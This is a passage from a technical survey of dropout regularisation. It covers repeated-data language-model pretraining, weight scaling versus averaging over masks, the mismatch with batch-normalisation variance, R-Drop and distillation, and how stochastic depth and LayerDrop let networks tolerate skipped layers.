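For larger models that overfit, Liu, Xu and colleagues recommend late dropout, which starts without noise and switches it on later. Mignacco and Mori derived the same order. It is hard to know in advance which order a network needs, because Liu, Xu and colleagues count a network as overfitting if it does better with ordinary dropout and as underfitting if it does better without, which means training it both ways. Their experiments offer some guidance, since the best drop rate fell, in some cases to zero, as the training set grew or the model shrank.

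### Language models that see each text once

Language models trained in a single pass over a huge body of text are an extreme case of plentiful data. Liu, Bauer and Manning tested dropout on BERT, which learns to fill in missing words, and on two sizes of Pythia, which learns to predict the next word. The models did better without dropout. Early dropout, which lasted for the first 35% of training, also gave worse results than no dropout.

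The harm grew with the amount of noise. In runs of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, averaged over three random seeds, p = 0.85 did less damage than p = 0.7, but the model still learned more slowly and less stably than without dropout.

Early dropout may have lasted too long in these tests. Liu, Bauer and Manning switched it off after 77,821 steps, whereas dropout improved the direction of ViT-T's gradients for only about the first 1,000. But the vision models benefited even when early noise lasted for up to half of training, so its duration is probably not the whole explanation. The paper also gives the length of the Pythia runs as 1.5 million steps in one place and roughly 220,000 in another.

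These results may seem to conflict with the theory of Mori and Mignacco, whose student also sees each example only once and still benefits from dropout. Like the student, language models learn from noisy labels, because the next word in a text is never fully predictable. The learning rate may explain the difference. In the theory, a well-chosen rate removes the need for dropout early in training, and Liu, Bauer and Manning used published training settings that other researchers had already tuned.

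Liu, Bauer and Manning also found that MEND, an editing method that changes a model's weights to replace a stored fact, succeeded more often on BERT models trained without dropout. A second method, which changes the model's internal activations instead of its weights, worked equally well on models trained with and without dropout. They suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact. That would fit the linear model's tendency to spread a prediction over duplicate features, but they did not look for such copies directly.

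In their account of how dropout declined, they mistakenly write that the original transformer used a drop rate of 0.3, or p = 0.7, in every layer. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, only the large English-to-German translation model used that rate. The base model used p = 0.9, and so did the large English-to-French model, which had eight times as many training sentence pairs. Some of the first transformers therefore already used light dropout, before BERT.

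Dropout helped the original transformer. On an English-to-German development set, the base model scored 25.8 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones. It scored 24.6 without dropout and 25.5 with p = 0.8. The model saw its training data many times, so this is consistent with the results for single-pass training. It trained for 100,000 steps on batches of about 25,000 English tokens (words or pieces of words), drawn from 4.5 million sentence pairs. For that to be a single pass, the average sentence would have to be more than 500 tokens long.

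### Language models that repeat their data

Repeating training data is becoming relevant again because computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text. In several papers from 2025 and 2026, language models trained on the same text dozens of times overfit badly under ordinary training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens. Its loss on held-out text was lowest after 16 passes and rose for the rest of a 100-pass run.

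Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of dropout in this setting in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* They trained models with about 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. Their comparison includes a diffusion language model, which learns to restore text after a random share of its tokens has been hidden. It also includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so acts as a penalty on squared weights. The table shows average accuracy on six tests of reading and common sense.

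| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token training, weight decay 0.1 | 46.83% |
| The same, with random input tokens hidden | 47.98% |
| Diffusion language model | 48.08% |
| Ordinary training, weight decay 0.5 | 49.95% |
| Ordinary training, dropout at p = 0.9 in the feedforward layers | 51.30% |

Dropout gave the largest gain, 4.5 points. In the feedforward layers, keep probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 worked well, while 0.5 was too noisy. In the attention layers, however, dropout with a keep probability of 0.9 stopped the held-out loss from rising but hardly improved the test scores.

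Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* that dropout or noisy inputs help an ordinary language model when data are scarce but cannot close the gap to a diffusion model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, an ordinary model with dropout outperformed the diffusion model.

The strength of the other regularisation may explain much of the disagreement. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained 257-million-parameter models on 100 million tokens. At the usual weight decay of 0.1, the ordinary model had a held-out loss of 3.88 and the diffusion model 3.60. When they used much stronger weight decay, and also tuned the ordinary model's learning rate and number of passes over the data, the ordinary model's loss fell to 3.42 and the diffusion model's to 3.48. The two models' losses are not strictly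 comparable, because the diffusion model's is an upper bound on its true loss. Even so, most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage came from weak regularisation of the ordinary model.

The same problem affects the comparison between dropout and weight decay. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the best weight decay for repeated data is about 30 times the standard value, or around 3 if the standard is 0.1. Gao and colleagues stopped at 0.5, while their results were still improving. Dropout's lead of 1.35 points might therefore shrink or disappear with higher weight decay. Dropout acts as a kind of weight penalty in linear models, so the effects of the two methods may largely overlap.

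Other researchers add noise to the text instead of the units. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) proposes dropping tokens to reduce overfitting when a model trains repeatedly on a small amount of text from one field. Chen, Zhang and colleagues replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones during training, which lowered the best held-out loss from 4.015 to 3.841. Hiding 15% of the tokens worked less well (3.910), perhaps because a wrong token is harder to spot than a missing one. They reached 3.805 by replacing fewer tokens, training on some reversed text and sometimes predicting tokens further ahead. All these changes are off during evaluation. Weight decay was only 0.033 in these runs, so stronger decay might have achieved some of the same gain.

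Xu and colleagues tested that possibility by adding noise to models whose weight decay they had already tuned. Their method trains on each passage twice per step, once intact and once with random tokens hidden, and does not change how the model runs after training. It lowered the held-out loss at all five model sizes and with every random seed. The reduction grew from about 0.006 at 72 million parameters to 0.03 at 1.4 billion, where the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. For training sets of 200 to 400 million tokens, they estimate that adding the noise is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. Each batch needs a second forward pass, so the method makes sense only when text is scarcer than computing power.

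## Why the noise is switched off at test time

Dropout trains random sub-networks, so the natural prediction for a new input is the average of their outputs. Sampling some of the masks gives an estimate of that average, but an accurate estimate is slow because it takes many passes through the network. Weight scaling approximates the average with a single pass through the full network, although the result is exact only in very simple models.

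### Four reasons for one fixed pass

A full average needs one pass per mask for every new input, and even 40 units have about a trillion masks.

Averaging over k random masks takes k forward passes. Rota Bulò, Porzi and Kontschieder (2016) used 100 per image in *Dropout Distillation*. Training happens once, but these passes must be repeated for every prediction.

A single random pass is as fast as a fixed one, but it adds error. Let f be the output of a random pass, f̄ the average output over all masks, and y the correct answer. As in the linear regression example, the average of a squared quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance, so

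E[(f − y)²] = (f̄ − y)² + Var(f).

The expected error of one random pass is the error of the average prediction plus the variance of the predictions, Var(f). Averaging k independent passes reduces this variance to Var(f)/k.

Suppose an output unit has inputs (1, 1), weights (2, −1), no bias and p = 0.5. The four equally likely masks give totals of 0, 2, −1 and 1. The unit applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), to its total z to get the probability that the network's input belongs to some class. The four probabilities are 0.500, 0.881, 0.269 and 0.731, with a mean of 0.595 and a variance of 0.054. If the input belongs to the class, so that y = 1, the mean has a squared error of 0.164. A single random pass has an expected squared error of 0.164 + 0.054 = 0.218, and averaging ten passes reduces this to 0.164 + 0.054/10 = 0.169.

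Switching off the noise also makes outputs repeatable. With the noise on, one mask in four in the example puts the probability below 0.5, so the same input would sometimes get a different label. Someone who submits the same photograph twice usually expects the same answer, and engineers can trace a fault more easily if they can reproduce it. Ioffe and Szegedy also wanted repeatable outputs when they replaced batch statistics with stored averages.

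### What weight scaling computes

Weight scaling halves the weights in the example to 1 and −0.5. The total is then 0.5, the mean of the four random totals, and its sigmoid is 0.622. The mean of the four probabilities was 0.595, so the fixed pass does not compute their ordinary average.

The fixed pass computes a rescaled geometric mean instead. The geometric mean of four numbers is the fourth root of their product. It is 0.542 for the four probabilities above and 0.329 for the probabilities of not belonging to the class (0.500, 0.119, 0.731 and 0.269). These means add up to 0.871 instead of 1, so both are divided by 0.871. This gives 0.622 and 0.378, and 0.622 is exactly the output of the fixed pass.

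The match is exact because the sigmoid gives a probability q whose odds, q/(1 − q), equal e^z, where z is the total. Multiplying odds therefore adds totals, so the geometric mean of the odds over all masks is e raised to the mean total, and weight scaling produces that same mean total. The same argument applies to the softmax function, which extends the sigmoid to several classes by making each class's probability proportional to e^z for its own total. Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, add that the result also holds exactly for a network with hidden layers if the hidden units are linear.

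In these cases the fixed pass also has a loss no higher than the average loss of the random passes, using the usual loss for classification, −ln of the probability given to the correct class. If the input in the example belongs to the class, the random passes have an average loss of 0.612 and the fixed pass has a loss of 0.474. If it does not belong, the losses are 1.112 and 0.974. The difference is 0.138 both times because it equals −ln 0.871, where 0.871 is the sum of the two geometric means. This sum is never more than 1, so the difference is never negative.

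The fixed pass is sometimes less accurate than the ordinary average. In the example, its squared error is lower if the input belongs to the class (0.143 against 0.164) but higher if it does not (0.387 against 0.354).

Weight scaling is exact for one softmax or sigmoid layer but approximate for deep networks. If the same unit is in a hidden layer and uses ReLU, the four masks give outputs of 0, 2, 0 and 1, which average 0.75. Weight scaling gives 0.5, a third too low. For a single ReLU unit, any error is an underestimate, because ReLU turns negative totals into zeros and so can only raise the average. Some of these errors may cancel in the next layer if it has both positive and negative weights, but that layer's own nonlinear function adds new ones.

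Ma, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Dropout with Expectation-Linear Regularization*, proved a limit on how far these errors can build up. Suppose each layer adds a gap of at most δ between its average output and its fixed output, and its outputs vary over the masks with a standard deviation of at most σ. Let B be the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a change in its input. For L layers with keep probability p, the total gap is at most

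(Bp)^(L−1) · δ + (δ + Bpσ) · (1 − (Bp)^(L−1)) / (1 − Bp).

As the network gets deeper, the limit levels off if Bp is below 1 and grows exponentially if Bp is above 1. With δ = 0.01, σ = 0.1, p = 0.5 and B = 1, the limit is 0.12 for both ten and twenty layers. Raising B to 3 makes it about 12 for ten layers and over 700 for twenty. The limit describes the worst case, so a network with a large B can still have a small gap.

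Ma and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why the max-norm cap works so well with dropout, since capping the weights also limits B. Their MNIST results give some support. In a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, the error was 1.19% for the fixed pass and 1.04% for the average of 100 random passes. With the cap, the errors were 1.05% and 1.02%. But the cap does not remove the problem, since a capped network with two layers of 4,096 units still had a clear gap (1.03% against 0.92%).

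### How close the fixed network comes

Warde-Farley and colleagues tested the weight scaling approximation on networks small enough to run with every mask, which removed any sampling error. Each network had two hidden layers of ten ReLU units and one sigmoid output, giving 2^20 masks. The seven two-class tasks were four pairs of MNIST digits, such as 1 and 7, two pairs of forest types, and an artificial task of telling whether a point lies inside a diamond. For each task they trained 50 networks with different settings and compared the test error of weight scaling with that of the exact geometric mean. They found no significant difference on any task.

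The geometric mean and the ordinary mean over the same masks gave test errors that never differed by more than 0.75 percentage points.

These results are reassuring about classification but less informative about the probabilities themselves. Test error depends only on which class gets the highest probability, and in the worked example 0.622 and 0.595 give the same label. Twenty hidden units are also very few. On full-sized MNIST networks, Srivastava and colleagues needed about 50 sampled masks to match weight scaling, and larger samples did slightly better, by well under one standard deviation.

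The approximation is less accurate in some convolutional networks. In this table, LeNet is a small network for digits, and Quick, Network in Network and AllConv are convolutional networks for small photographs. The results in the last column come from averaging the outputs of 100 random passes.

| Source | Network | Data set | Error of fixed network | Error of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rota Bulò and colleagues | LeNet, dropout in one layer | MNIST | 0.67% | 0.67% |
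| Rota Bulò and colleagues | LeNet, dropout in all layers | MNIST | 0.51% | 0.49% |
| Rota Bulò and colleagues | Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 11.16% | 11.04% |
| Rota Bulò and colleagues | AllConv | CIFAR-10 | 11.20% | 10.60% |
| Rota Bulò and colleagues | Quick | CIFAR-10 | 18.15% | 16.78% |
| Rota Bulò and colleagues | Network in Network | CIFAR-100 | 35.28% | 35.05% |
| Rota Bulò and colleagues | AllConv | CIFAR-100 | 32.46% | 30.99% |
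| Ma and colleagues | Three convolutional and two fully connected layers | CIFAR-10 | 12.82% | 12.16% |
| Ma and colleagues | The same | CIFAR-100 | 37.22% | 36.01% |

The fixed network never does better here than the average of 100 random passes, and it does up to 1.5 points worse. Rota Bulò and colleagues note that the gap is larger in networks with several dropout layers, which fits the idea that errors build up from layer to layer. Weight scaling is still the practical choice for most uses because it needs one pass instead of 100.

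### Whether the sub-networks form an ensemble

Weight scaling makes the most sense if dropout trains an ensemble, a collection of models whose predictions are worth averaging. Warde-Farley and colleagues tested whether it does in two experiments on all ten MNIST digits.

In one experiment, Warde-Farley and colleagues separated the effect of averaging from the effect of sharing weights. They trained 360 networks, each with its own weights, its own random selection of the training data and a single fixed mask. The average of all 360 had a test error of 1.66%, compared with 1.06% for one dropout network with the same settings. Averaging many masked networks is therefore not enough to match dropout, and sharing weights seems to regularise the sub-networks. However, the comparison favours dropout, because the settings had been tuned for it and 360 networks is far fewer than dropout trains.

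The other experiment used dropout boosting, a variant named after boosting, which trains each new model to improve the combined prediction of a group. Dropout boosting draws masks exactly as dropout does, and each step changes only the weights of the sub-network that the mask selects. Ordinary dropout trains that sub-network to give the right answer on its own, while dropout boosting uses a loss based on the prediction of the whole ensemble, approximated by weight scaling.

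Warde-Farley and colleagues reasoned that if dropout works by making a network robust to noise, boosting with the same noise should work too. They trained networks with 50 different settings, using ordinary training, dropout and boosting for each. Dropout was consistently better than ordinary training, but boosting was on average no better. They concluded that the noise alone does not explain dropout's benefit, and that it is useful to treat dropout as an ensemble.

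That conclusion is slightly too strong. Dropout boosting never penalises a noisy pass for a wrong answer, so it puts little pressure on the network to become robust to noise. The experiment does show that random weight updates are not enough, and that it matters whether each sub-network learns to predict on its own.

### Stored variances that no longer fit

Weight scaling keeps the mean input to the next layer the same in training and at test time, but not the variance. This causes problems with batch normalisation, which records variances during training and uses them at test time.

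*Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2018) calculates the size of the mismatch. Suppose an activation has mean c and variance v across the data. If the scaling happens in training, dropout leaves the mean at c but raises the mean of the square from c² + v to (c² + v)/p, so the variance in training is (c² + v)/p − c².

At test time, the variance is simply v. If batch normalisation comes directly after dropout, the ratio of the test variance to the stored one is

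v / ((c² + v)/p − c²).

With c = 0 the ratio equals p. With c = 1, v = 1 and p = 0.5 it is 1/3, so the stored variance is three times what it should be. The layer divides by the square root of the stored variance, so the standard deviation of its outputs is only 58% of what it should be. Later layers then receive inputs on a different scale than in training, and their own stored statistics are wrong as well.

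The effect appears even on training images. When Li and colleagues switched networks trained with p = 0.5 from training mode to test mode, without changing any weights, accuracy on those images fell sharply, which overfitting cannot explain.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Adjusting for Dropout Variance in Batch Normalization and Weight Initialization*, had already found a remedy that takes little compute. After training, they ran the training data through the network once more with dropout off, updating only the stored variances. They tested this without data augmentation on DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers.

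| Data set | p | Error with old variances | Error with new variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.8 | 1.92% | 1.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8 | 5.62% | 5.38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.8 | 22.65% | 22.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.7 | 23.91% | 22.48% |

On CIFAR-100, the correction helped three times as much at p = 0.7 as at p = 0.8, as one would expect if stronger noise makes the stored variances less accurate.

Correcting the statistics does not always make dropout worthwhile. Li and colleagues placed dropout with p = 0.5 directly before the last batch normalisation layer of every block, later re-estimated the means and variances, and averaged the errors on CIFAR-100 over five runs.

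| Network | No dropout | Dropout, old statistics | Dropout, new statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network, 110 layers | 23.73% | 32.45% | 26.57% |
| ResNeXt, 29 layers | 17.78% | 19.04% | 18.24% |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 19.17% | 21.08% | 20.70% |
| DenseNet, 100 layers | 22.58% | 31.45% | 26.98% |

New statistics recovered about half of DenseNet's loss and two-thirds of the 110-layer network's, but only a fifth of Wide ResNet's. All four networks still did worse than they did without dropout, so wrong statistics are a large part of the problem but not all of it. Dropping half the activations in every block may be too much noise for these networks.

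The mismatch shrinks if a convolutional layer lies between dropout and batch normalisation, especially in a wide network. The layer sums many activations, and the dropout noise is independent across them, so it partly averages out while any signal they share adds up. Li and colleagues showed that the variance ratio then depends on (Σw)²/Σw², where the sums run over a unit's incoming weights. On CIFAR-10 this quantity averaged 2.9 in the 110-layer residual network and 52.7 in Wide ResNet. If the activations have zero mean and a correlation of 0.1, their formula gives variance ratios of 0.54 and 0.86 at p = 0.5.

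This helps explain why dropout works in Wide ResNet but rarely in other networks with batch normalisation. Adding dropout before the last convolution of each block lowered Wide ResNet's CIFAR-10 error from 3.97% to 3.81% but raised DenseNet's from 4.72% to 5.63%.

Another solution is to put dropout after the last batch normalisation layer, where no stored variance depends on it. Li and colleagues tried this with p = 0.8 in three large ImageNet networks. The error fell by about 0.2 points in each, for example from 21.70% to 21.48% in a 200-layer residual network.

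They also proposed a gentler kind of noise called Uout, which multiplies each activation by 1 + r, with r drawn uniformly between −β and β. When the mean activation is zero, any independent noise with mean 1 and variance s gives a variance ratio of 1/(1 + s). For Uout this is 3/(3 + β²), or 0.997 at β = 0.1, which they compare with 0.9 for dropout at p = 0.9. Uout shifts the variance less only because its noise is weaker, with a variance of 0.003 at that setting compared with 0.11 for dropout. Uout did lower the error of most networks slightly, usually by 0.1 to 0.3 points at the best β.

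### Training methods that narrow the gap

Ma and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss to bring the fixed network closer to the average over masks. For each training example, they run one random pass and one fixed pass, and penalise the squared distance between the two outputs. They call the method expectation-linear because the average and fixed outputs would agree exactly if the network were linear in its masks.

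As in the variance argument, the expected squared distance between a random output and the fixed output is the squared gap between the mean random output and the fixed output, plus the variance of the random outputs. The penalty therefore pushes the sub-networks' outputs closer to one another as well as to the fixed network's output.

With this penalty, the error of the fixed network in the earlier table fell from 12.82% to 12.20% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.22% to 36.25% on CIFAR-100. One pass was almost as accurate as the average of 100 passes in the network trained without the penalty. Averaging 100 passes in the network trained with the penalty brought little or no further gain (12.21% and 36.10%). A stronger penalty shrank the gap further, but beyond some point accuracy stopped improving.

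Dropout distillation leaves the original training unchanged and adds a second stage, in which Rota Bulò and colleagues train a new network, without dropout, to copy the outputs of the old one with dropout on. Computing the average output as a target would be too slow, so each step uses the output from a single random mask. This works because the expected squared distance from the random targets equals the squared distance from their average plus the targets' variance, which the new network cannot change. The network that best matches the random targets therefore also best matches their average. Rota Bulò and colleagues proved the same for a family of losses that includes the one they used.

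The second stage took 30 passes through the data in the experiments. It needs no labels, so it can improve a finished network using new, unlabelled images. It lowered the Quick network's error from 18.15% to 17.20%, about 70% of the way to the error of the 100-pass average. On CIFAR-100, it lowered AllConv's error only from 32.46% to 32.07%, about a quarter of the way. The new network can also be smaller than the old one. A version of Quick with about 40% fewer parameters had an error of 18.02%, slightly below that of the full network with weight scaling.

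Ma and colleagues compared both methods on AllConv:

| Data set | Weight scaling | Expectation-linear | Distillation | Average of 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.18% | 10.86% | 10.81% | 10.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.50% | 35.10% | 35.07% | 34.43% |

The two methods perform almost equally well, and neither reaches the average. The CIFAR-100 errors are about three points higher than those of Rota Bulò and colleagues. Ma and colleagues could not reproduce those earlier CIFAR-100 results.

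Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *R-Drop*, compare two random passes with each other and leave the fixed pass out of training. Each example goes through the network twice with different masks, which gives two sets of class probabilities, P₁ and P₂. The loss is

−ln P₁(y) − ln P₂(y) + (α/2) · [KL(P₁‖P₂) + KL(P₂‖P₁)],

where y is the correct class and α sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of P₁ · ln(P₁/P₂), which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are equal. In the worked example, two masks that give probabilities of 0.881 and 0.269 have a penalty of 0.92α, while two that give 0.881 and 0.731 have a penalty of only 0.07α.

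R-Drop improved results on a wide range of tasks. The table gives BLEU scores for translation, an average score for GLUE (a set of eight language tests) and accuracy for ImageNet.

| Task | Model | Without R-Drop | With R-Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small translation tasks, average | Transformer | 32.44 | 34.68 |
| English to German, 4.5 million sentence pairs | Large transformer | 29.12 | 30.91 |
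| English to French, 36 million sentence pairs | Large transformer | 42.69 | 43.95 |
| GLUE | BERT-base | 82.85 | 84.06 |
| GLUE | RoBERTa-large | 88.93 | 89.73 |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer, 86 million parameters | 83.97% | 84.38% |

Running each example twice resembles doubling the batch size, so Liang and colleagues tested that separately on German-to-English translation. Doubling the batch raised the score only from 34.64 to 34.93, while R-Drop raised it to 37.25. Each step took about 10 milliseconds with R-Drop and 9 with the doubled batch, but R-Drop needed more steps to converge. The strength of the penalty also affected the score, which was 36.05 at α = 1, highest at α = 5 and slightly lower at α = 10. A third random pass per example made almost no difference to the score (37.30).

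It is less certain that R-Drop works by narrowing the gap between training and use. Liang and colleagues proved that a small difference between sub-networks limits the gap, but only for a linear model followed by a softmax. Making the sub-networks agree also restricts what the network can fit, which is itself a form of regularisation. In their training curves, the ordinary transformer soon overfitted, while R-Drop kept the loss on held-out sentences lower. This regularisation could explain the higher scores even if the gap had not changed.

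*R-Block* (2023) applies the same idea to convolutional networks. Each image passes through two sub-networks with different regions dropped, as in DropBlock. The loss combines the classification error with the KL divergence between the two outputs.

*ChannelDropBack* (Neiterman and Ben-Artzi, 2024) removes the gap between training and testing by keeping noise out of the forward pass. It runs the full network on every example and computes all the slopes as usual. It then picks a layer at random and updates only a random selection of its channels, meaning the sets of weights that each produce one feature map. The paper describes the other layers inconsistently. According to its formula, they all stay frozen in that step, but the text also says that the first four layers always train normally.

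The forward pass contains no noise, so dropout's variance shift cannot arise. A network with batch normalisation still switches from batch statistics to stored ones at test time, so Neiterman and Ben-Artzi's claim that the trained and deployed networks are exactly the same is not quite true in that case.

The reported gains are mostly small. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 74.73% to 75.08% for an 18-layer residual network and from 75.56% to 76.28% for a 34-layer one. When a vision transformer was fine-tuned, the method raised its accuracy from 81.32% to 82.03% on ImageNet but lowered it from 98.95% to 98.80% on CIFAR-10. MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, gained more than five points on CIFAR-100, far more than any other model. Neiterman and Ben-Artzi do not report the variation between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

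The ChannelDropBack paper's comparison with other methods is not reliable. The paper reports that ResNet-50 reached 77.55% on CIFAR-100 with ChannelDropBack, compared with 76.51% without noise and 77.42% with DropBlock. But its figures for no noise, dropout, DropPath and SpatialDropout match, to two decimal places, those that Ghiasi and colleagues published for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the same keep probabilities. Four exact matches on a different data set are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

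Earlier experiments also suggest that noise outside the forward pass helps less. In Gastaldi's tests of shake-shake, random factors in the backward pass alone gave only a small part of the gain. Dropout boosting, whose loss depends on the fixed network's prediction, did no better than ordinary training. Removing noise from the forward pass makes it the same in training as at test time, but may lose much of the noise's intended benefit.

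## Tolerance of missing or disturbed parts in the fixed network

The effect of training noise on the weights remains after the noise is switched off. Training with random removal lowers the average loss of many sub-networks, so if someone later removes parts of the same kind, what remains closely resembles a sub-network that training has already improved. Ghiasi and colleagues showed this kind of tolerance in feature maps by applying DropBlock at inference.

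The tolerance need not extend to other disturbances, because spreading information over many units protects against the loss of a few but not against a coordinated change in all of them. If ten units each contribute 0.1 to a total of 1, losing one lowers the total by only a tenth. But an adversarial input can weaken all ten at once, and if it halves each contribution, the total also falls by half.

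A network may also tolerate only as much removal as it experienced in training. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, point out that a network can withstand dropout by copying one unit's information to a few others, and that training encourages only as many copies as the noise requires. They trained small networks on MNIST with p = 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, using either correct labels or random ones, which a network can only memorise. All the networks kept nearly all their training accuracy until the share of missing units reached the share dropped in training. Beyond that point, accuracy soon fell in the networks trained on random labels, as this argument predicts. Networks trained on correct labels held up much better, and about equally well at all three values of p.

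Ordinary dropout prepares a network for the loss of random units, but random losses are not the most harmful. In *Excitation Dropout* (2018), removing the units most relevant to the answer did more harm after ordinary dropout than after a variant that targets such units in training. Training for tolerance can also reduce accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), dropping half the feature maps of one layer in training greatly reduced the harm from removing any single map later, but the full network was 2% less accurate.

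### Skipping residual blocks

Residual networks tolerate some missing blocks even without noise in training. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, removed single blocks from a trained 110-layer network. Its CIFAR-10 error did not change noticeably, except for a modest rise when they removed one of the few blocks that shrink the feature maps. Removing any layer from a 15-layer network without skip connections reduced accuracy to chance. Veit and colleagues attribute the difference to skip connections, which let a signal go through each block or around it, so removing one block leaves half of the possible paths intact.

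This natural tolerance has limits. Removing ten random blocks raised the error from about 6% to around 20%, and removing 20 made it far worse. Training with stochastic depth made little difference to how much losing a single block harmed the network, so any large benefit would have to appear when many are missing.

*Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* reports such a benefit. On average over many random choices of blocks, a 110-layer network lost accuracy much more slowly after training with stochastic depth than after ordinary training. The researchers used this to let small devices trade accuracy for speed:

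1. They train the network with stochastic depth.
2. They skip each block in turn and rank the blocks by the accuracy lost. The first block in each of the network's three segments always runs, which leaves 51 of the 54 blocks to rank.
3. They skip the least important block, then the two least important, and so on, and measure the accuracy and running time of each version.
4. They keep the versions that offer the best trade-offs between accuracy and time, which were 32 of the 51 for this network.

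The ranking avoids testing each of the more than 100 trillion ways to choose 30 blocks out of 51. It ignores the possibility that two blocks are harmless to lose separately but not together.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 0.23% with 20 blocks skipped, but it fell to 81.51% with 36 skipped. A 20-layer network, which has only nine blocks, reached 91.44% when trained separately, so heavy skipping is a poor substitute for a smaller network. However, skipping lets a device change depth from one image to the next without loading new weights.

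This was tested on a small computer board that received images at varying intervals. If an image arrived while the board was busy, the software discarded it and began skipping one more block. After a long enough idle period, it skipped one fewer. The table compares the results with those of ordinary networks that always run every block.

| Network | Data set | Change in accuracy | Images processed | Images processed per watt |
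|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers | CIFAR-10 | −6.64% | 1.48 times | 1.54 times |
| 110 layers | CIFAR-10 | −3.13% | 1.97 times | 2.00 times |
| 20 layers | CIFAR-100 | −2.40% | 1.15 times | 1.18 times |
| 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | −0.71% | 1.22 times | 1.26 times |

The paper's abstract reports a twofold gain in power efficiency and an accuracy loss of 0.71%, but these figures come from different data sets, and the twofold gain came with a loss of 3.13%. The researchers also used the test set to choose which blocks to skip, so the accuracies are probably slightly too high.

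SkipNet adds small trained layers that decide for each image which blocks to run. It was more accurate than using a preset list of blocks in all four cases compared. However, its extra layers made the 20-layer networks slower than the originals, and its running time varied by a factor of up to 13 from image to image. A preset list gives a predictable running time, which matters in uses such as driving.

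### Shallower transformers from one training run

Fan, Grave and Joulin had already applied the idea to transformers in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019). Their LayerDrop method removes whole layers at random in training, usually with a survival probability of 0.8. After training, users can cut the network to the depth they want, typically by keeping every other layer.

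Fan and colleagues cut a 16-layer language model trained with LayerDrop to eight layers. Without further training, its perplexity on validation text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, was 20.78, and further training lowered this only to 20.56. Across several tasks, the shortened models did better than models of the same depth trained from scratch, while models trained without LayerDrop did badly when shortened. The 110-layer image network compared less well with a smaller one, but it had lost two-thirds of its blocks rather than half.

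Which layers are missing matters as much as how many. Removing consecutive layers did much more harm than removing every other layer, especially when they made up the first or last half of the model. The first layers process the input and the last ones prepare the output, so the remaining layers cannot easily replace them. Searching for the best eight layers to keep was only marginally better than keeping every other layer.

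Fan and colleagues also give a simple rule for choosing the survival probability during training. If r of N layers will be kept later, the probability is r/N, or 0.5 for eight layers out of 16. Their models tolerated the loss of more layers than this rule predicts, but the researchers still recommend 0.5 for users who want very small models.

*Don't Drop Dropout* extends the evidence to much larger language models. Its recommended schedule starts with the straight-line rule for survival probabilities, then raises every layer's probability to 1 by the end of training. The last layer's probability started at 0.4 in the 1.8-billion-parameter model and at 0.2 in the 3.9-billion-parameter one. The table shows the loss on held-out text, where lower is better. "Early exit" means stopping after three-quarters of the layers and passing the result directly to the output step.

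| Parameters | Training | All layers | Every other layer skipped | Early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | No noise | 1.849 | 4.260 | 3.943 |
| 1.8 billion | Stochastic depth | 1.836 | 2.282 | 2.329 |
| 3.9 billion | No noise | 1.732 | 6.446 | 3.834 |
| 3.9 billion | Stochastic depth | 1.745 | 2.129 | 2.143 |

The models kept this tolerance even though the noise had fallen to zero by the end of training, and the full models lost little or no accuracy. But the shortened models are still weak for their size. At half depth, the 3.9-billion-parameter model had a slightly higher loss than an ordinary model with 503 million parameters (2.110).

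Self-speculative decoding makes use of a weak, shortened model without losing accuracy. A subset of the layers quickly drafts several tokens, and the full model checks them together and corrects any errors. This made the 3.9-billion-parameter model 1.54 times as fast after training with stochastic depth, but only 1.02 times as fast after ordinary training.

Tolerance again depended on the pattern of removal. Models trained by dropping only every other layer were the most tolerant of skipped middle layers, but were no better at early exit. The straight-line rule helped with both, though less with skipping.

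The more common way to prepare a model for early exit is to train every layer to produce a usable answer, using the sum of a separate loss for each layer. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) found that this does not always work. When T5-large, a text-generating model, used only its first few layers, its output scored almost zero for overlap with the reference texts. It also produced abnormally long sentences, so stopping early took more time.

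### Adversarial robustness without noise in use

Ordinary dropout in training does not seem to make a fixed network more robust to adversarial inputs. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) tested 20-layer residual networks trained with dropout. With dropout turned off, they did no better under attack than a network trained without it. Two recent papers do report gains from other kinds of training noise.

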